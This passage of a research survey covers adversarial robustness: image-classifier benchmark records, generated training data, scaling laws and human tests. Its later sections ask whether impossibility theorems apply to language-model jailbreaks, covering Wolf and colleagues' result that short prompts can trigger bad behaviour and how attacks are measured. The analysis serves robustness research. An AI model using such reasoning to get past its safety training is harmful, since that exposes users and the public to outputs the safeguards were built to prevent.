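| 2024 | MeanSparse, a modification made after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The 2020 figure is for training on CIFAR-10's own photographs. With extra photographs from elsewhere, the same design reached 65.9%.

All of these results are from before 2025. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust networks from RobustBench in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. It lists MeanSparse as the most robust, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the 73.7% network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on the same leaderboard. Two years without a new entry could mean that the approach is running out of improvements, or only that researchers have moved on to other problems.

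For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, RobustBench uses half the budget, 4/255. The best network, again with MeanSparse, has 62.1% robust accuracy and 78.8% ordinary accuracy, while the best ordinary network reaches 91.0%. By Bunzel's count, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet networks used no extra training data, so progress on ImageNet has come mainly from network design and training methods.

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of his comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The gap has been shrinking, since robust networks became more accurate on both unaltered and adversarial CIFAR-10 images between 2020 and 2024.

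### Training on generated images

Most of the rise from 57% to 71% came from artificial training images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000 images, then trained a robust network on a mixture of real and generated images.

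They tested networks of three sizes, from smallest to largest:

| Network | Robust accuracy, original images only | With 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.6% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.4% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.1% | 66.1% |

The generated images added 8 to 9 points at every size, though the networks in the last column also trained for longer. Going from the smallest network to the largest added 6.5 points without generated images and 7.6 with them.

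A generator can help even when it has seen only the images that the classifier already has. Gowal and colleagues' explanation is that the generated images are as close to unseen photographs as to the training images. They found the nearest neighbour of each of 10,000 generated images among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. About 29% were closest to a training image and 29% to a test image, which the generator had never seen. They compared this with mixup, a common way to make extra training images by blending pairs of existing ones. About 90% of the blends were closest to a training image and only 4% to a test image, which may be why mixup does little for robustness.

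Even unrealistic generated images can help. Gowal and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million images from these distributions. The images were extremely blurry, but mixing them with the real ones still added 0.9 points.

Two years later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer image generator with almost the same training method. People could not tell the two generators' images apart, but the new images were closer to real photographs by a standard statistical measure. The largest network reached 70.7% robust accuracy with 50 million new images, compared with 66.1% with 100 million old ones. A smaller network needed only a million new images to match its earlier result with 100 million old ones.

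This progress complicates the claim that a lack of data limits robustness. The network with 70.7% robust accuracy used no photographs beyond the original 50,000. Those photographs, together with the assumptions about images built into the generator, therefore held enough information for at least that much robustness, but earlier training methods had failed to extract it.

Gowal and colleagues studied robust training with unlimited data by treating the output of a generator called BigGAN as the real world. They trained networks on its images and tested them on 10,000 new ones. As the share of BigGAN images in the training data grew, robust error fell, and networks of every size came close to zero at the usual budget of 8/255. So current networks and training are good enough for this imitation of CIFAR-10. The same may not be true of real photographs, which are more varied, but the result suggests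 that much of the remaining error comes from a mismatch between training and test images.

### How far more compute would go

Debenedetti and colleagues studied how far computing power alone can improve robustness. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, the training objective, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and tried each with and without a million generated images. The best robust accuracy at each level of compute followed a power law with an exponent of only 0.01. Ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%.

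That curve describes a particular set of training methods and is probably too pessimistic. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce the result of Gowal and colleagues with the same network and settings, they got 59.9% instead of 63.6%, and concluded that such methods are sensitive to small details. Wang and colleagues reached 65.5% with the same size of network, the same number of generated images and equally long training. That is 5.6 points above the 59.9% result, about twice the gain that the power law gives for a hundredfold increase in compute.

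Bartoldson and colleagues included the quality of the generated images in their scaling laws. They trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images, which came from seven versions of image generators, some deliberately poor. For perfect images, the fitted formula is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms vanish as the network and the training set grow, but the 0.48 remains. On their data, robust accuracy was close to 1.26 − 0.75 × loss, so unlimited size and unlimited perfect data would give a robust accuracy of about 90%. With generated images of the quality available to them, the constant rises to 0.56 and the limit falls to about 84%.

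Progress toward the limit is very slow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training compute grows with the product of parameters and images, so halving the remaining distance takes about 370 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best network. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. Running that many would take 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

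For their best network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples, their formula gives 73.7%, the same as the AutoAttack result. This is 16 points below the 90% limit. About 4 of those points are lost to the network's limited size, 6 to the limited number of images and 6 to the images' imperfect quality.

The limit is less certain than these figures suggest. No network in the study came within 15 points of it, and a second formula that fits the same data gives a limit of about 87%. The constants also describe only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could change all of them, including the 0.48.

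The scaling laws implied that the 2023 record-holder was too large for the number of images it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same compute to train a network less than a third of its size on more images, and it reached 71.6%, about a percentage point higher.

More recent scaling studies measure other things. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the rate of successful attacks falls by 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. But the study averaged over random noise, masks, inserted objects and images in unusual styles, and did not search for the worst change to each image. Good results on such tests are weak evidence of robust accuracy, since networks with ordinary training can cope with random noise and still fail under every deliberate attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses deliberate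 attacks, but on text classifiers, such as spam filters. Larger models needed less adversarial training, relative to the compute already spent on their general training, to bring the attack success rate down to 10% or less.

### What people see in attacked images

Bubeck and colleagues cite human vision as evidence against the first explanation. This works only if people withstand the worst change within the budget, and nobody knows how to compute that change for a person. To attack a network, researchers calculate how each pixel affects its output, which they cannot do for a brain. They therefore compute attacks on networks and show the altered images to people. People who misread these images are vulnerable, but those who read them correctly might still be fooled by a change aimed at human vision.

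People do make mistakes on such images, and Bartoldson and colleagues review several experiments that tested this. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered images to fool convolutional networks, then showed them briefly to people and asked for a quick classification. The changes made people less accurate, but generally did not reduce accuracy when people had enough time. This left open the possibility that people are robust when they look carefully.

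Later results weaken that defence. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that ℓ2 changes to detailed ImageNet photographs could fool people too, at sizes that researchers often describe as barely noticeable. The changes worked better on people when the attacked network was robustly trained, and extra viewing time did not always help. One likely reason is that robust networks rely on features more like those people use, so an attack on such a network has to alter what people see. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found that subtle changes computed for networks influence human perception.

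Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect at the benchmark's own budget. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, including those it got wrong without any attack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions of these images, without a time limit, and then the originals. On average they got about 64% of the attacked versions right, around 25 percentage points less than for the originals. Assuming they would get all the other test images right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%.

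The team also misread about one in nine of the original images, so roughly a third of their mistakes would probably have occurred without an attack. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and those that defeat a robust network tend to be unclear. Three colleagues who knew the study's purpose are also a small and unusual sample.

To separate unclear images from clear ones, Bartoldson and colleagues combined people's answers with those of GPT-4, a language model that can also read images. They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four answers were right, or if one person answered correctly with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images no longer showed their original class. In 39% of those, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had turned the picture into a plausible image of something else. The rest had become too ambiguous to recognise. Without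 the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%.

The human estimate and the fitted limit are both close to 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for both. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the second formula gives 87% and the human figure depends on which network the attack targeted. The human figure also does not measure human robustness, because the attack was not designed to fool people. Under one that was, they might do much worse than 90%. GPT-4 correctly classified 44% of the images that had fooled the network, but Bartoldson and colleagues warn that this does not make it more robust than the network, since the attack was not aimed at GPT-4 either.

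Human vision is therefore good evidence that a classifier can be right about most images altered to fool a different classifier, but weaker evidence that any classifier can withstand the worst change of up to 8/255 to nearly every image.

### How the record bears on the four explanations

The trained networks are more direct evidence against a hard geometric limit than human vision is. If AutoAttack finds nearly all the adversarial examples, a network with 75% robust accuracy shows that the unavoidable robust error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is at most about 25%. By the same reasoning, the best network in 2018 showed only that this error was at most 56%.

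Geometry probably still accounts for some of the remaining error, because some changes within the budget alter what an image shows. The 727 invalid images account for about 7 of the 26 percentage points of robust error in Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The other 19 points come from images that people or GPT-4 could still recognise, although a different change within the budget might have made some of them unrecognisable too.

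The evidence on data is mixed. More and better images have helped at every stage, as one would expect from the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. According to the scaling formula, they account for about 12 of the 16 points still missing. But much of that improvement came from generators trained on the same 50,000 photographs. A training method that made better use of the photographs might not need the generated images at all. The apparent shortage of data would then be a weakness of current training methods.

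Network size seems to matter less. It accounts for only about 4 of the missing points, and with the same compute, a smaller network did better than a larger one. Size is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the failures on CIFAR-10. This doesn't contradict the law of robustness, which concerns how smoothly a network can fit noisy labels.

The hardness theorems are the most difficult to test against empirical results. Their extreme form, in which fast learners do no better than chance, does not fit the results on images. A weaker version, in which the last 10 or 20 points of robust accuracy are intractable, is consistent with compute that grows 370-fold for each halving of the distance. However, an inefficient training method would produce the same curve, and the scaling laws cannot distinguish the two explanations because they hold the method fixed. The improvements since 2020 slightly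 favour the explanation that training is inefficient, since several of them, such as the better generator and the smaller network with more images, raised robust accuracy without requiring more compute.

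## Whether the results apply to language models

A language model answers a prompt by generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Jailbreaks resemble adversarial examples, but most of the impossibility theorems do not apply to them because text does not meet the conditions of the proofs. A few newer theorems concern language models directly and rest on different assumptions.

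### Distance and dependence between words

The geometric proofs need a distance between inputs. For texts of a fixed length, this can be Hamming distance, the number of positions where two texts have different tokens. It is a crude measure of similarity. Inserting a word at the start shifts all the later words and can change nearly every position, while replacing "now" with "not" changes only one word but can reverse the meaning.

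The product-space theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues assumes independence, but the tokens in real text depend on one another, and this dependence can make the argument fail completely. If tokens were independent, the theorem would imply that, for a classifier with 1% error on texts of 1,000 tokens, 96 token changes are enough to reach an error from at least 99% of texts.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each word of a 1,000-word document is English or French, and a classifier errs on the 1% of documents with the most French words. Documents have 500 French words on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The errors start at about 537 French words, and 99% of documents have at least 463, so replacing at most 74 English words with French ones makes the classifier err on nearly all of them.

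Now suppose that each document is in a single language, with 99% in English and 1% in French, and that the classifier errs only on documents that are entirely French. Its error rate is still 1%, but an adversary needs 1,000 changes to turn an English document into an error, so the robust error stays at 1% even if the adversary may make 999. The first word determines the language of all the others, so the documents form two clusters that are as far apart as possible.

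Real text lies between these extremes. Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration Inequalities for Dependent Random Variables via the Martingale Method*, prove that concentration of measure still holds if the influence of each word on later ones fades fast enough. Their simplest case is a Markov chain, where each word depends only on the one before. Let θ be the most that changing the current word can change the probability that the next word falls in any given set. For texts of 1,000 words and a 1% error rate, their bound implies that about 206/(1 − θ) word changes are enough to reach an error from 99% of texts. That is 412 changes at θ = 0.5, but at θ = 0.8 it is more than the 1,000 words in the text, so the bound is useless.

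In English, θ is close to 1, because the words that can follow "Los" hardly overlap with those that can follow "of". θ describes only the worst pair of words, so a value close to 1 does not prove that text lacks concentration of measure. But a document's language, topic and author usually stay the same throughout, and the theorem failed in the example because of this kind of long-range dependence. The polynomial-time attack of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody also requires independence, so it does not transfer to text either.

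Theorems with a density cap are no more applicable to language models. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, of which 100 could plausibly come next at each position. Sensible texts of 1,000 tokens then make up one part in 500^1,000 of all strings of that length, so the density cap must be at least about 10^2,699. Shafahi and colleagues' argument for a limited number of changed positions gives no guarantee once the cap exceeds about 10^434, even if the adversary may replace every token.

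The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues does not apply to language models, because it assumes a generator whose output varies smoothly with its random input. A language model does generate text from random numbers, but a tiny change in one of them can alter an early word and, with it, everything that follows.

### Which prompts count as changed versions

The learning-theory results assume that each input has a perturbation set, meaning the changed versions an adversary may use, and that the same answer is right for all of them. For images, researchers use all changes up to a given size. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why prompts have no agreed perturbation set. The right label for an image depends on the image, so it makes sense to allow only small changes. Replacing a cat with a dog changes the right label and is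 not an interesting attack. A language model, however, should never give certain harmful answers, whatever the prompt, so researchers nearly always let the adversary use any prompt. They still need exceptions, because a model that merely repeats harmful text supplied by the user reveals no new weakness.

The 2026 sample bounds of Hanneke and Shaeiri and of Montasser transfer best to language models because they hold for any perturbation sets and don't require a measure of distance between inputs. The set for a prompt could contain all its paraphrases and translations, and the number of training examples needed would not depend on the size of the set. But the bounds assume that the learner knows the sets and that there are only two labels, which fits a filter that labels prompts "allow" or "block" but not a chatbot that writes free text.

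If the adversary may use any prompt, the guarantee still holds but is useless. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful. A filter that allows some prompts and blocks others has a robust error of 100%, because the adversary can replace any harmful prompt with one the filter allows and any harmless prompt with one it blocks. The filter with the lowest robust error, 1%, allows every prompt, including the harmful ones.

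Realistic filters may also need an enormous number of examples. A network with 100 million 16-bit parameters has a VC dimension of at most 1.6 billion. If some setting of the parameters makes no robust errors, Hanneke and Shaeiri's simplest bound guarantees an expected robust error of at most 10% only after almost a trillion labelled prompts, though far fewer may be enough.

A small change of wording can also change the right answer, such as by turning a question about a safe dose into one about a lethal dose. The sample bounds do not account for this because they use the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, Gourdeau and colleagues' pessimistic results apply.

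The hardness constructions extend easily to language models because text can encode any string of bits, but they are as artificial for text as for images. Related cryptographic arguments suggest that no fast filter can detect every harmful prompt.

### A model as a mixture of behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem that needs no distance between prompts. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness, and assume that:

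- The model's distribution over texts is a mixture, αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, of a badly behaved component P₋ and a better-behaved one P₊, with α above zero.
- Whatever text came before, the next sentence from P₋ has an average score of at most γ, which is negative.
- On text drawn from P₋, the relative entropy between the two components' predictions for the next sentence averages more than β, however long the text already is.

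Then for any ε above zero, some prompt with a length of

( ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ) / β

sentences brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε.

In the proof, the prompt serves as evidence about which component is producing the text. When the text is typical of P₋, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^β or more, so about ln(1/α)/β sentences are enough to offset P₋'s low initial weight.

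Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of two to seven sentences. Even training that makes the bad component a million times rarer adds at most three sentences. Generating 100 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds less than one. Under further assumptions, fixed instructions before the prompt add sentences roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the adversary needs more text in total, because the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a safeguard.

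The theorem's mixture assumption requires a component that stays bad after every possible text. Anyone can write a model's distribution as a mixture, for example by grouping the sources of its training text, but that mixture may not contain such a component. Wolf and colleagues describe their result as covering, within their framework, any behaviour that has a finite probability, but a finite probability is not enough without this component.

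Suppose a model makes each sentence rude with a probability of 1%, regardless of what came before, so no prompt can raise this probability. The theorem does not apply to this model, because the weight α of a component that is always rude would have to be zero. The model writes n rude sentences in a row with probability 0.01ⁿ, and α cannot exceed this however large n is.

Language models adapt to the text before them, which makes the mixture view plausible. But the mixture describes the whole text, including the user's words, while alignment training rewards the model only for its own responses. Such training might teach a model to respond politely to rude text instead of continuing it. If it did so reliably enough, no persistently bad component would remain. Whether current training achieves this must be tested empirically, since it can't be derived from the theorem.

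The experiments offer some support for the theorem. Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a separately trained model in place of P₋. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the fitted values. However, the behaviours they tested were mild, such as disagreeableness. The theorem covers only the next sentence, not a long and accurate set of harmful instructions. It also assumes that the model's only defences are its training and instructions, so it does not cover methods that intervene in the model's internal activity while it runs.

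They also found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without alignment training. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour less likely but easier to trigger.

### A volume argument for answers

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, adapt the volume argument for images to the probabilities of a model's answers. They split a prompt into a concept, which is its subject, and a query, which is the way it asks. The adversary may change only the query. For a given prompt, the probabilities of the n possible answers form a list of n numbers that add up to 1, and the set of all such lists is called the simplex. Its harmful zone contains the lists in which harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. They assume that:

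- The concept alone determines which answers are possible in the real world.
- Alignment training makes harmful answers less likely but does not eliminate them, and few of the model's possible answers are irrelevant.
- The adversary can find queries that move the list of probabilities by up to ε towards the harmful zone.

For a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, the original prompt or a changed query then reaches the harmful zone with probability at least

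1 − D · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With H harmful answers, a is of the order of (H − 1 − (n − 1)p)/√((n − 1)p(1 − p)), so a rises with H. D is the highest density of trained models, relative to a uniform distribution, in the part of the simplex more than ε from the harmful zone. D has the same role as the density cap V on the sphere, and the same weakness.

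With 10 harmful answers, 10 safe ones and p = 1%, only about one part in 10¹⁵ of the simplex lies outside the harmful zone. If models were spread evenly over the simplex, nearly all of them would be harmful even without an attack. But alignment training aims to put models outside that zone. If it reliably put them more than ε away from it, D would be at least 10¹⁵ and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

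Su and colleagues consider this unlikely because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, and people can write only a limited number of safe answers. The number of wordings matters much less if training spreads probability unevenly, since a single refusal could receive 99.9% of the probability.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption about the adversary. In the image theorems, the adversary chooses the changed input directly, whereas here the adversary chooses words and the model determines how the probabilities change. The theorem does not establish that a suitable query exists or how different it must be from the original.

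Su and colleagues used their analysis to improve alignment training. The usual method penalises a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, but that earlier version still gives harmful answers some probability. For harmful requests, they instead compared the model with the earlier version's answers to a safer prompt. Across 11 kinds of test prompt, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one collection of requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. A helpfulness score fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. These results support the training method but do not test whether jailbreaks are unavoidable.

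### Limits from logic and from training

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that no robust guardrail can enforce a policy on prompts. The argument can apply only to guardrails that must also allow acceptable prompts, because a guardrail that blocked every prompt would never let a forbidden one through. Proving that perfect enforcement is impossible does not establish how often a guardrail fails or how hard its failures are to find.

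*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between a model's reward and its relative entropy from the original model. It finds that choosing the best of several answers comes close to this limit. The trade-off concerns how much reward a model can gain from training, not how it behaves on the worst possible prompt, so it places no limit on robustness to jailbreaks.

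### Measuring robustness

Rando and colleagues report that the automated attacks used on images work much less well on text, because tokens change in discrete steps and there is no formula for "harmful" that an attack could optimise. They judge that human experts still find worse failures than automated searches do. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed AutoAttack on an image network.

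Counting successes is also difficult. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but these judges make mistakes and may be open to attack too. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a near-perfect score while missing harmful answers that the judge also misses. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so any test must also measure helpfulness. Companies may change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

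One objection to the pessimism of Rando and colleagues is that language models pose an easier problem than images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that a harmful request can take many forms, so it is still hard to define what it means for a model never to comply, and to check that it never does. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but see little improvement against worst-case prompts.

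For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions. They mention, for example, letting the adversary add only a fixed-length passage to a prompt. This would give the sample bounds a known perturbation set, but someone would still have to decide which answers are harmful.
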